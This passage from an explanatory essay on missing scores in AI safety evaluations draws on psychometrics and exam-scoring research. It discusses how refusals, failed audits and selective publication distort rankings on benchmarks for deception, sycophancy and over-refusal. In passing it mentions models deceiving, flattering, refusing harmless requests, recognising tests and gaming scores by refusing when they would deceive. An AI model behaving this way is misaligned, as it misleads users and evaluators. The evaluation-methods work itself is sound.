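If the score is missing for only one model, the ranking can change. Take two more invented models, L and N, with scores in standard deviations above or below average:

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Composite |
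|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| N | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Without its OR-Bench-Hard score, L has an available-score average of 1.0 and overtakes N. Regression based on the published correlations predicts −0.76 for L's missing score, which gives a composite of 0.41 and restores the right order. The prediction would typically be off by 0.64 standard deviations, which moves the composite by 0.21. Regression can't help in the same way with truthfulness, because the correlation between that factor and refusal strictness is 0.01.

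Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tried reversing the scores on OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score on any of the three benchmarks meant a stricter model. With this change, 25 adaptively chosen items reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. The reversed composite is a good measure of strictness but would be a bad measure of safety, since refusing harmless requests raises it.

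Missing scores also affected which models this analysis describes. Of the 192 models, 23 were excluded because they lacked results on at least one benchmark, and these included three of the six Claude models. Excluding every model with a judge failure cut the remaining 169 to 134. This second rule was very strict because a single failure among 5,067 items excluded a model. If judge failures were independent, a failure rate of about 1 in 22,000 would exclude that many models.

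### Generalizability and one missing benchmark

Generalizability theory measures how far interactions undermine a ranking. As *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains, it asks how well a score obtained under one set of conditions carries over to other conditions that the researcher would have accepted equally. For models scored in S scenarios, the generalizability coefficient is

G = V_model / (V_model + V_interaction / S)

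V_model is the variance of the models' general levels, and V_interaction is the variance of their reactions to particular scenarios, including noise. G is 1 if the models keep their relative positions in every scenario and 0 if they have no consistent differences. G omits scenario effects because they shift every model's score equally, which leaves the order unchanged.

The complete running example, with B's original score of 9 in S4, has no interactions, so G is 1. If that score is 4 instead, the interactions have an estimated variance of 2.08, which is more than enough to account for the small differences between the models' means. The estimate of V_model is then slightly negative, at −0.25. Researchers by convention replace a negative estimate with 0, so G is 0. With only three models, a single unseen score can move G across its whole range.

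A real study ran into a similar problem. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organize a model's work, for example by splitting a question into parts. The 60,112 scored responses had a gap: after exclusions, Gemini 3 Pro had no sycophancy results. Gringras calculated the coefficient for a composite of the four benchmarks in several ways:

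| Treatment of the gap | G | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drop Gemini 3 Pro | 0.251 | 0.000 to 0.879 |
| Drop the sycophancy benchmark | 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.87 |
| Keep all valid cells | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.89 |
| Use the data from before the exclusions | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.75 |

These treatments do not all compare the same things. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark removes a trait on which the models behaved very differently. When a scaffold split up the sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 16.8 percentage points fewer non-sycophantic answers, while Llama 4 gave 18.8 points more. Dropping Gemini keeps the trait but removes the model with the highest overall safety rate. That rate, 89.2 percent, depends on Gemini's missing sycophancy score, because models did worst on that benchmark. If Gemini had scored 34.5 percent on sycophancy, the other models' average, its mean over four equally weighted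 benchmarks would be about 76 percent, below the 80.5 percent that Gringras reports for Opus.

The intervals matter more than the differences between the estimates, because with five or six models the data are compatible with both a useless composite and a very reliable one. Gringras therefore concludes that the study does not support using a composite for deployment decisions, but does not claim to have shown that composites are unreliable. The interaction between model and benchmark made up an estimated 58.8 percent of the random variance. Using 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds would raise the projected coefficient only to 0.51.

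*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) found similar instability in models' stated preferences. The study used five prompt formats to ask eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing memories between conversations. The coefficient for how a model ranked the outcomes was 0.348, and Hung estimated that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. Of the variance that distinguished one model's ranking from another's, 87.6 percent depended on the format. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too few usable answers, so these estimates rest on the other five.

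### Response bias and stable traits

Scores can also agree for the wrong reason. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 29 instruments that psychologists use to measure personality and attitudes to risk to 56 models. They compared the results with those of 20,993 people for personality and 1,507 for risk.

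Their method relies on reverse-keyed items. On a neuroticism scale, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the score, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. A neurotic respondent should agree with the first statement and disagree with the second. A respondent with a response bias leans toward one end of the scale whatever the statement. If F and R are the average raw answers to ordinary and reverse-keyed items, and the scale's midpoint is 3, then

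trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

A model that averages 4 on both kinds of item has a neutral trait level of 3 and a bias of +1. An evaluator with only the ordinary items would call it neurotic, and one with only the reverse-keyed items would call it calm.

In people, the two averages had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 on the five personality traits, as they should if the answers reflect the traits. In AI models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81. The researchers estimated that response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. Removing the five models that gave the same answer to every item did not change the sign of any correlation.

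On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between a model's answers to different items was 0.61, but on balanced instruments it fell to about zero. Across all 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items and this apparent consistency had a correlation of −0.95. An evaluator who tested a gap-filling method by hiding some answers on an unbalanced scale could therefore predict them quite well from the rest, but the predictions would capture the model's bias instead of the trait. Accurate predictions of hidden scores don't show that the scores measure the trait.

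The finding has limits. Most of the 56 models were open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and half of those had fewer than about 7.5 billion. The ten proprietary models had about half the average bias of the open ones, though still more than the average person. Some of the statements, such as "I like to go to parties", make little sense for an AI system. The instruments also asked for ratings or choices between labeled options, so a model could favor one end of a scale or one label. In an audit such as Petri, the tested model has no scale to use, although the judge scoring it might favor one end of a scale.

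There is also evidence that models have stable traits. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) accepted a trait as measurable only if a model's answers were reliable and related to other measures in the expected ways. Meyer and colleagues' results make reliability weaker evidence of a trait, because a consistent bias also makes answers look reliable. If the answers also predict what a model does outside the questionnaire, bias alone is a less likely explanation.

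In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) separated each model's general leaning from its differences on particular words. They had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how emotionally arousing or how morally good each word's meaning is. Their equation has an effect for each word, an effect for each model's general leaning, and an interaction between the two. The interactions accounted for 16.9 percent of the variance on average, far more than chance would produce. They were also consistent across scales, because a model's unusual ratings on one scale were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other 13 than from other models' ratings.

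So the models have a stable individuality, but it consists of the interactions that an additive model leaves out. Kriegmair and Wulff acknowledge that it is unknown whether this individuality affects what models do in real conversations.

Behavior in agent tasks gives some support for broader traits. Zhao and colleagues required each feature to reach a correlation of 0.3 across tasks. They chose this threshold because correlations between people's behavior in different situations rarely exceed it.

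Psychologists have long debated how personalities can be stable when these correlations are so weak. *Change is Hard* (2026), a study of people playing different games, describes two answers. Seymour Epstein found that behavior becomes much more consistent when researchers average it over many occasions. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that people have stable if-then patterns, such as being talkative with friends but quiet with strangers. The version of B that flatters everyone except people in distress has an if-then pattern.

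Averaging helps with a model's mean much more than with a particular missing score. Suppose every pair of scenarios has a correlation of 0.3. The average over ten scenarios then has a reliability of

10 × 0.3 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 0.81

which is good by most standards. But that average explains only 24 percent of the variation in an eleventh scenario. Models can therefore have real, measurable traits even though nobody can reliably predict how one of them will behave in a test it has not taken.

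### Profiles without a composite

Several of these researchers recommend against a single safety score. Gringras proposes a scorecard with a row for each safety property and a column for each way of running the model. It deliberately omits an overall score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise evaluators to report distinct abilities separately and to justify the weights in any overall score they do publish.

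In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and also chose not to merge the results. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.10 across the four benchmarks. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four unrelated ones. They found no sign of agreement, though with so few models and benchmarks they could have missed some.

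Missing scores strengthen the case for reporting traits separately. If a profile has no deception score, readers can see the gap, and the sycophancy score isn't affected. In a composite, the same gap changes the total by an amount readers can't determine. Perley-Robertson and colleagues observe that prorated totals in risk assessments cover every item for people with complete records and various subsets for everyone else, although all the totals look alike.

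The reply is that somebody still has to make a single decision, such as which of two models to buy or whether to release one. Without a published composite, the decision-maker has to weigh the traits privately, perhaps inconsistently, and nobody else can check the weights. No weights are needed if one model is better on every trait, but when each is better on something, choosing between them implies a judgment about which trait matters more.

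A composite score can still be valid when the generalizability coefficient is low, because the coefficient measures how well a ranking would carry over to other benchmarks. If a regulator cares about four particular benchmarks, has set their weights in advance and has all the scores, the composite correctly summarizes those results, including any interactions between models and benchmarks. The composite is openly formative, so it doesn't require safety to be a single trait. But when a score is missing, the regulator again has to assume something about how the model would have behaved.

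One compromise is to publish the profile and show how the decision depends on the missing score. Model D scored 2 for sycophancy and 3 for over-refusal, with weights of 0.3 and 0.2, and had no score for deception, which had a weight of 0.5. If x is the missing score, D's composite is 1.2 + 0.5x, which ranges from 1.2 to 6.2. Model E's complete composite was 4.5. D is therefore the better choice only if its deception score is below 6.6, and the buyer can run the deception scenarios to find out.

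## When a score is missing because of how the model behaved

Running a scenario that lacks a score does not always produce one. A model may refuse the task before it reaches the point where it could deceive anyone, or its behavior may break the run. A developer may also leave a score out of its published results because it looks bad. Such scores are probably missing not at random (MNAR), because the gaps depend on the behavior the profile is supposed to describe.

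The gaps can also vary widely between models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them abstain. Even when the correct answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0 percent for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63 percent for the most cautious model.

### Refusals and undefined traits

If a model refuses to play a salesperson, it produces no sales pitch to score for deception. A deception score would have to describe what the model would have done if it had not refused, so the score is arguably undefined rather than missing. Medical researchers face the same question when some patients in a quality-of-life study have died. A judge's failure to score a transcript is different because the behavior still happened, and a better judge could score it.

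Evaluators handle refusals in different ways. The scoring rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) count an open refusal to disclose something as not deceptive, the same result as an honest answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, treats lying, honesty, and evasion or refusal as separate outcomes. A third option is to leave refusals out and calculate the rate of deception among the remaining runs.

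The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two more invented models, U and V, each run the same 100 scenarios once:

| Model | Refused | Reached the decision | Deceived | Rate among all runs | Rate among runs that reached the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 80 | 20 | 10 | 10% | 50% |
| V | 20 | 80 | 20 | 20% | 25% |

U deceives less often overall, but more often when it gets as far as a decision. The two rates are related by

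rate among all runs = share that reached the decision × rate among those runs

As before, the first rate shows how common deception is overall. The second is useful to someone who plans to make the model refuse less, though it may not stay at 50 percent once U attempts tasks it used to refuse.

The second rate also compares the models on different scenarios, because each model's refusals determine which of its runs count. Suppose V reached the decision in all 20 of the scenarios where U did, and deceived in 12 of them. On those shared scenarios, V's rate is 60 percent and U's is 50 percent, so U is the more honest model. V's overall rate of 25 percent was lower only because it also included 60 other scenarios, in which V seldom deceived.

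A model's knowledge can affect the denominator in the same way. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests whether a customer-service agent wrongly denies a customer something the company owes. Before the conversation, the same model answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to. The study scores deception only if that answer is correct, to avoid mistaking ignorance for lying. The rule is sensible, but a model that understands only the simplest policies will get a deception score based on the simplest cases. Readers need to see how often each model passed the knowledge check as well as its deception rate.

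### Omitted exam answers

Exam researchers have argued for decades about a similar problem, how to score skipped questions. Students skip some questions because they don't know the answer and others because they are bored or short of time. Researchers have taken three main positions.

The first is to score omitted questions as wrong, which is called zero imputation. Lord (1973) argued in *Estimation of Latent Ability and Item Parameters When There Are Omitted Responses* that they "cannot properly be treated as wrong". A milder version gives partial credit on multiple-choice questions, such as a quarter of a point for a question with four options, because the student could have guessed.

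The second is to ignore omissions and estimate ability from the other answers. This is valid if the answers are missing at random (MAR), but it overestimates the ability of students who skip what they can't do.

The third is to model the tendency to omit. *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions* describes a version by Holman and Glas, which gives each student a second latent variable, ξ, for the tendency to respond. In its simplest form,

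P(student answers question i) = σ(ξ − β_i)

where β_i is higher for questions that more students skip. The model estimates ξ together with ability, θ, and allows the two to be correlated, so a student's omissions also provide evidence about ability. But it assumes that, for a given ξ, students are equally likely to skip a question whether or not they would have got it right.

Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, studied how omissions affect estimates of ability, and the Mislevy–Wu model drops this assumption:

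P(student answers question i) = σ(ξ − β_i − δx)

Here x is 1 if the student would have answered correctly and 0 otherwise. If δ is 0, this is the previous model. If δ is −10, students who know the answer almost always give it, so nearly every omission comes from a student who would have answered incorrectly, and it is right to score omissions as wrong.

Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, tested these methods on simulated answers from 1,500 students to 20 questions. The table shows the error in the students' average ability, in standard deviations, when 10 percent of answers were missing:

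| Which answers students omitted | Score as wrong | Ignore | Model the tendency to omit | Mislevy–Wu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong ones (δ = −10) | about 0 | 0.16 too high | 0.15 too high | about 0 |
| Mostly wrong ones (δ = −2) | 0.05 too low | 0.11 too high | 0.10 too high | about 0 |
| Right or wrong alike, given ξ (δ = 0) | 0.14 too low | 0.04 too high | about 0 | about 0 |

The Mislevy–Wu model did well throughout, but Robitzsch generated the answers from that model. Among the other methods, neither scoring omissions as wrong nor modeling the tendency to omit was always safer.

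### Nineteen ways to score PISA

Robitzsch then applied 19 scaling models to mathematics results from PISA 2018, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. The data covered 167,092 students in 45 countries. On average, 8.4 percent of answers were missing, with country rates ranging from 1.2 percent in Malaysia to 18.8 percent in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

Several of the 19 models gave nearly the same results, so Robitzsch reported country means for 11 of them, on a scale with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. A country's highest and lowest means differed by 5.0 points on average (range 1.5 to 12.5), compared with an average standard error of 2.2 points from sampling students. Countries moved 2.4 places in the ranking on average. Ireland moved the most, between 15th and 23rd, while Singapore and Hong Kong stayed first and second throughout.

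The order of two countries could depend on the method:

| Country | Answers missing | Mean, omissions scored as wrong | Mean, omissions ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 5.8% | 505.2 | 499.9 |
| Sweden | 12.7% | 491.8 | 501.3 |

Ireland leads by 13.4 points in one column and trails by 1.4 in the other. Almost half of Sweden's missing answers were to questions at the end of the test that students had not reached.

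A version of the Mislevy–Wu model fitted best in 44 of the 45 countries. For questions with written answers, the median δ was −2.61, so the odds of answering were about 14 times as high for students who would have been right as for equally responsive students who would have been wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the odds were only 1.6 times as high. This is plausible, since a student can guess at a multiple-choice question but has little to write if they don't know the answer.

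However, as Molenberghs and colleagues showed, a MAR model can always fit the observed data just as well, so the estimate of δ depends on assumptions, such as that ability follows a bell curve. Robitzsch also thinks fit should play only a minor role in choosing a method.

Robitzsch's more important argument is that if omissions don't count, a country can game the results by telling students to skip questions they can't answer, which raises its mean. On the other side, Pohl, Ulitzsch and von Davier argued in 2021 that current scores mix ability with working speed and willingness to answer, and do so differently for different students. They want to report the three separately. According to Freie Universität Berlin, where Pohl works, country rankings can change depending on which aspects of test-taking get the most weight.

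The gaming argument applies to AI models too, but while a zero penalizes a student for skipping a question, it gives a model that refuses the best possible score on a harmful trait such as deception. Leaving refusals out of the score can also help a developer whose model refuses only when it would otherwise deceive. Scoring every refusal as deception would remove the incentive to refuse, but it makes no sense to call a model dishonest for openly declining. A separate refusal rate, together with an over-refusal score, shows the downside of refusing to get a better score without mislabeling refusals as deception.

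Unlike examiners, AI evaluators can run the same scenario again. If a model refuses in four of ten runs, the other six show what it does when it proceeds, but they can't prove what it would have done in the four it refused.

### Simulated gaps in language-model data

Qu and colleagues tested their 2026 IRT framework on all three kinds of gap in a simulation with 1,000 artificial models and 1,000 questions, repeated 50 times for each setting. They measured how well each method recovered the ranking of the models, and the error in its estimates of question easiness and the underlying scores.

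| Kind of gap | How the researchers made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MCAR | Deleted up to 80% of answers at random | Errors grew with the share missing; the new method was about as accurate as the best alternatives |
| MAR | Made answers more likely to be missing further down and to the right in the table | Similar |
| MNAR | Picked questions at random and deleted every wrong answer to them | The new method still ranked models well; mirt, a standard IRT package, returned no estimates |

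These results are encouraging, but real gaps may be harder to handle than the simulated ones. In the second test, a model's position in the table was unrelated to its ability, so the gaps did not depend on any score. Under Rubin's definitions they were MCAR, though unevenly spread. In the third test, each affected question kept only its correct answers and so provided almost no information about ability, but the estimates could rely on the remaining questions, which had no gaps. If a model refuses across most of a deception suite, there may be no comparable set of complete scenarios to rely on.

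*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* simulated a different pattern, in which weak systems faced easy tests and strong ones faced hard tests. In its example of eight security products with 67 percent coverage, the ranking by simple averages correlated at 0.809 with the true ranking, while the IRT ranking matched it exactly. IRT could correct for which tests each system faced because the results did not determine which scores were missing. The paper warns that IRT may still be biased when the results do determine which scores are missing.

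Gaps that depend on unseen scores also make it harder to choose a method for filling them. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) compared ten ways of filling in survey answers. When answers were MAR, ranking the methods by accuracy on individual answers gave a similar order to ranking them by error in the final estimates, with a correlation of 0.83. When answers were MNAR, the correlation was 0.01. An evaluator who hides some known scores at random and tests how well a method recovers them may therefore learn little about how it handles refusals.

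### Filtered refusals and failed audits

Evaluators often remove unusable answers before scoring. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, examined how this affects bias audits. They gave three small open models prompts about people who differed in nationality and mental health, and collected 720 responses. A typical filter removed 158 responses, and 154 of these were confirmed refusals by Llama 3.1.

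In the first half of the data, Llama refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. An audit that drops refusals misses this difference. Including them in the scoring did not help, because the bias detectors were designed to judge text. For example, when Llama acted as the judge, it flagged responses about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as those about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.03 because the judge rated most refusals as unbiased, which made the treatment of North Koreans look fairer.

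In the second half of the data, a filter that looked for "can't" with a straight apostrophe missed 20 refusals with a curly one, all of them about North Koreans. Fixing this raised the ratio of refusal rates from 1.15 to 1.76. The researchers recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the rate of bias among completed answers, and putting answers that begin with a disclaimer in a third category.

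Petri's users face similar choices when an audit goes wrong. Meridian Labs advises them to check four measures first: whether the AI auditor failed to set up a coherent scenario, whether the conversation got stuck in a loop, whether the model recognized the test, and how realistic the scenario was. If these scores are poor, users should read the transcript, then drop or rerun any audits that did not work.

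This is good advice when the auditor is at fault, because its confusion isn't evidence about the tested model. But loops and test awareness depend partly on the tested model, so dropping those audits can bias a comparison. Suppose a model would score 2 in ten mild scenarios and 6 in ten provoking ones, for a mean of 4. If its evasive replies cause loops in eight of the provoking scenarios and the evaluator drops them, its mean falls to 2.7. A second model that scores one point lower in every scenario but never causes a loop has a mean of 3, so it looks worse than the first.

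Dropping a failed scenario for every model ensures that all models are compared on the same scenarios, but it means one model's behavior affects what the others are tested on. Rerunning the scenario is better if the failure was an accident. But if a model refuses in 80 percent of runs, rerunning until it completes the scenario produces a score that reflects only the other 20 percent. Evaluators can limit this problem by fixing the number of attempts in advance and publishing how many each model needed.

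### Selective publication

With published results, the developer may decide which scores anyone sees. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that model providers often publish their own evaluations selectively. In the running example, suppose each developer had all four true sycophancy scores but published only those of 5 or below:

| Model | Published scores | Published mean | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 | 3 | 5 |
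| B | 3, 5 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 4 |

All three look better than they are, and C loses its lead over A. An additive model would recover the correct differences between them, because the missing scores differ from the published ones only in how provoking the scenarios were. It can't correct for a developer who hides results that are bad for that particular model. If a model's scores in equally provoking scenarios follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, publishing only the better half lowers its published mean by about 1.6 points.

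The economist James Heckman developed a method for such cases. One equation predicts whether a score is published, and another predicts the score. The correlation between their errors, ρ, shows whether scores that are more likely to be published than the first equation predicts also tend to be higher than the second predicts. To estimate ρ reliably, researchers need an instrument, a variable that affects whether a score is published but not the score itself.

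*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) shows that the method depends heavily on the instrument. In a simulation with strong selection, one version's average error where data were scarcest was 0.002 with an instrument and 0.778 without one. Giving more weight to underrepresented data did not solve the problem, even when Howe used the exact probability that each point would appear. The 90 percent intervals contained the truth only 43.1 percent of the time.

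Howe also tried the method without an instrument on published machine-learning results. In 8 of 13 fits, ρ went to +1 or −1, a sign that the data could not determine it. One suggested instrument is the release date of the test dataset. A model released before a sycophancy test existed may lack a score for a reason unrelated to its behavior, but the date helps only if the evaluator can separate its effect from real differences between older and newer models.

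Epoch AI faces this problem because its index includes some scores from developers' own reports. It acknowledges in its *FAQ* that these scores might be cherry-picked and that relying on them alone could bias its estimates. So it also runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which report scores regardless of the outcome.

This only partly addresses the cause of the problem. If three of a model's ten scores come from its developer and are each 5 points too favorable, a simple average is still 1.5 points too favorable. Fitting the index with and without developers' scores would show how much those scores affect it. For behavioral traits, the remedy works only if someone outside the company has run the tests.

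### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who doesn't want to assume anything about the missing scores can fill every gap with the lowest possible score, then with the highest. The true mean must lie between the two results. On a 0-to-10 scale, the running example gives:

| Model | Gaps filled with 0 | Gaps filled with 10 | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 3.75 | 6.25 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 4 |

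All three ranges overlap, so the eight scores don't settle the order of any two models without further assumptions.

The bounds also show what the evaluator would need to know. If a is A's missing score in S1 and b is B's in S4, then

B's mean − A's mean = (b − a − 3) / 4

This can be anything from −3.25 to 1.75. B is more sycophantic only if its missing score is more than 3 points above A's. The true difference is 7, but a reader can't be sure of that from the table.

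Bounds are more useful when few scores are missing. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests how well AI models predict the survey answers of 430 real people. It lets each missing prediction error take any value from 0 to 1, the full range. In 256 of 270 comparisons, the direction of the difference stayed the same whatever values the missing errors took. After also accounting for which people were sampled, the paper reports 102 clear differences, compared with 117 when it ignored the gaps. Most of the uncertainty came from sampling rather than missing answers.

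### Sensitivity analysis

Worst-case bounds give every possible score the same weight, even scores that nobody would expect. Sensitivity analysis falls between these bounds and a single assumption. The evaluator starts with predictions that assume MAR, makes them progressively worse or better, and checks at what point the conclusion changes.

In the running example, the additive model predicts 2 for A in S1, 9 for B in S4, and 3 and 5 for C in S2 and S3. The table below adds the same amount to all four predictions, keeping each score between 0 and 10:

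| Change to missing scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| +2 | 5.5 | 6.25 | 5 |
| +4 | 6 | 6.25 | 6 |
| +5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.5 |

The order from least to most sycophantic stays C, A, B until the missing scores are 4 points worse than predicted, when C ties with A. At 5 points worse, C becomes the most sycophantic, because it has two missing scores and the others have one each.

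The gaps may have different causes, so the evaluator should also change one model's scores at a time. If only the prediction for A is wrong, A overtakes B if its S1 score is above 6. A score that high seems unlikely in S1, the mildest scenario, where B scored 3 and C scored 1, unless the log shows that A's flattery was too extreme for the judge to score.

Another form of sensitivity analysis is to change the whole method. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, normally excludes refusals. It also repeats the analysis with each refusal replaced by the most common answer to that question, and combines this change with other choices to produce 48 versions.

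Robitzsch proposes including the variation between methods in the published uncertainty. Ireland's PISA mean had a standard deviation of 2.6 points across the 11 methods. Combining this with a typical sampling error of 2.2 points gives √(2.6² + 2.2²), or about 3.4 points. The result depends on which methods the researcher includes, and adding several near-copies of one method would make the uncertainty look smaller than it is. An evaluator therefore has to justify the list of methods, just as they would a single method.

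## Planning which traits and scenarios to leave out

Most tables of AI scores have gaps that nobody planned. The raw data for *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6 percent of the cells had a score. An evaluator who controls a whole round of testing can choose the gaps in advance.

Survey researchers have long left out some questions on purpose because people get tired. *Planned Missing Data Designs in Educational Psychology Research* (Rhemtulla and Hancock, 2016) describes a study of a suicide prevention program in schools. Of the students who received the full questionnaire before the program, 21 percent skipped the follow-up three months later, compared with 7 percent of those who received a short version.

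Planned gaps are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the evaluator fixes the patterns before testing and assigns them to models at random, because no score can then affect which scores are missing. Rhemtulla and Hancock add that the patterns have to be randomly assigned to individual students, not whole classrooms. Similarly, if all of one developer's models ran the same scenarios and another developer's models ran different ones, the evaluator couldn't separate differences between developers from differences between scenarios.

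The lottery doesn't explain unplanned gaps. *Psychosocial Burden and Supportive Care Needs of Informal Caregivers* (Haufschild, Oechsle and colleagues, 2026) describes an ongoing study of people whose relatives are in palliative care. Each weekly questionnaire contains 29 or 30 of 61 questions. The researchers will fill in the planned gaps and the missing answers in separate steps, because the questions people leave unanswered may not be random.

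### The three-form design

The most common plan of this kind works as follows:

1. Divide the questions into a common block, X, and three partial blocks, A, B and C.
2. Make three forms, each containing X and two of the partial blocks.
3. Give each person one form, chosen at random.

| Form | X | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAB | yes | yes | yes | – |
| XAC | yes | yes | – | yes |
| XBC | yes | – | yes | yes |

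When 40 questions are split into four equal blocks, each person answers block X and two of the other three. That is 30 questions, which saves a quarter of the work. Two thirds of people answer block A, but only one third answer both A and B. Graham, Taylor and colleagues describe the same saving in *Planned missing data designs in psychological research* as a way to include 33 percent more questions than any one person has time to answer.

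Using more partial blocks makes the forms shorter, but fewer people then answer any particular pair of blocks. If each form contains two of s partial blocks, there are s(s − 1)/2 forms. Rhemtulla and Hancock give these figures, which leave out the common block:

| Partial blocks | Share of questions each person answers | Number of forms | People who answer a given pair of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
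| 3 | 67% | 3 | 1 in 3 |
| 4 | 50% | 6 | 1 in 6 |
| 5 | 40% | 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 6 | 33% | 15 | 1 in 15 |

The caregiver study uses six partial blocks, so it has 15 forms.

Researchers usually spread the questions that measure one trait across all the blocks. A person who misses block C then still answers some questions on every trait, and those answers carry information about the missing ones. In *A novel item-allocation procedure for the three-form planned missing data design*, Lang, Moore and Grandfield (2020) recommend assigning questions to blocks at random if each trait has at least 12 questions. In their tests on scales of 13 and 14 questions, this worked as well as spreading the questions deliberately. For 5 to 11 questions, they suggest a random draw that puts at least one in every block, and for four questions, they suggest putting one in each block.

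Some questions belong in the common block, X, regardless of where random assignment would put them. Lang and colleagues put background questions there, such as age, along with any single question that is important by itself, because no similar question can replace it. Rhemtulla and Hancock give the example of suicidal thoughts. In an AI evaluation, a scenario that tests for the most dangerous behavior should go there for the same reason.

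### What precision is lost

Planned gaps do not bias a suitable analysis, but they do make its results less precise. Rhemtulla, Savalei and Little (2016), in *On the Asymptotic Relative Efficiency of Planned Missingness Designs*, calculated the loss as

relative efficiency = (standard error with complete data / standard error with planned gaps)²

One example has six questions in three blocks, with no block that everyone answered. When the questions were only weakly correlated, the relative efficiency was about 2/3 for a question's mean and about 1/3 for the covariance between questions in different blocks. These are the shares of people who answered the one question and both questions, respectively. The confidence intervals are 22 and 73 percent wider than with complete data.

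Giving every question to a third fewer people would require the same number of answers as planned gaps do, with a relative efficiency of 2/3 for every estimate. Planned gaps did better than this for covariances between blocks only once the correlations reached about 0.6. When the researchers predicted a question in one block from questions in another, the efficiency stayed near 0.35 however strong the correlations were.

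Latent variable models gave better results when each trait had questions in every block, and adding a common block helped further. But behavior in different situations is often only weakly correlated, as discussed in the section on stable traits, so the scores an AI evaluator keeps are unlikely to make up for most of those left out.

### Booklets in school assessments

Large school assessments take the idea much further. Gonzalez and Rutkowski, in *Principles of multiple matrix booklet designs and parameter recovery in large-scale assessments*, call it matrix sampling, because the organizers sample both students and questions. The eighth-grade mathematics test in TIMSS 2007, an international assessment, had 215 questions in 14 blocks. Each booklet held two of these blocks, and each block appeared in two booklets, so the booklets were linked in a chain.

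A *balanced incomplete block* design goes further and puts every pair of blocks together equally often. *Example of a BIB Design*, from the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs a national assessment called NAEP, pairs five blocks in ten booklets so that each pair appears once. Each block comes first in two booklets and second in two others, in case students do worse later in the test. *Sample Block Design* describes a larger version with 13 blocks in 26 booklets of three.

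Pairing every block with every other block lets researchers calculate the correlation between any two. If no booklet contains both geometry and statistics, researchers cannot check directly whether students who are good at one are good at the other.

These assessments are designed to describe groups, such as the students of a country, and do not give individual students a score. Gonzalez and Rutkowski show why with a simulation of 4,000 students and 56 questions:

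| Questions per student | Correlation of estimated with true ability | Estimated gap between richer and poorer students (true gap 1.39) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.869 | 1.10 |
| 16 | 0.925 | 1.24 |
| 24 | 0.946 | 1.30 |
| 56 | 0.974 | 1.36 |

With eight questions, the standard error for a student of average ability was 0.40 to 0.50, on a scale where abilities had a standard deviation of about 1. If two such students' estimates differ by 0.5, there is roughly a 22 percent chance that the student with the lower estimate is actually more able. With 56 questions and a standard error of 0.18, the chance is about 2.5 percent. However, random errors of 0.45 in individual estimates produce an error of only 0.014 in the average of 1,000 students.

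The last column shows that averaging does not remove shrinkage. The assessments therefore include group membership in the statistical model and draw several "plausible values" for each student from the range of abilities that fit that student's answers. Researchers use these values as they would the filled-in tables in multiple imputation. *When Large-Scale Assessments Meet Data Science*, which uses TIMSS data, warns that plausible values are unsuitable for reporting an individual student's achievement.

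Planned gaps cause similar problems in clinical tests. Rhemtulla and Hancock describe a study by Huff, Anderson and Tambling (2015), who removed 25 or 50 percent of the answers from complete clinical questionnaires and averaged the rest. The resulting scores differed significantly from those based on all the answers. Huff and colleagues advise using planned gaps for individual patients only when the answers to a scale's questions are strongly correlated.

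### ARTEMIS-A

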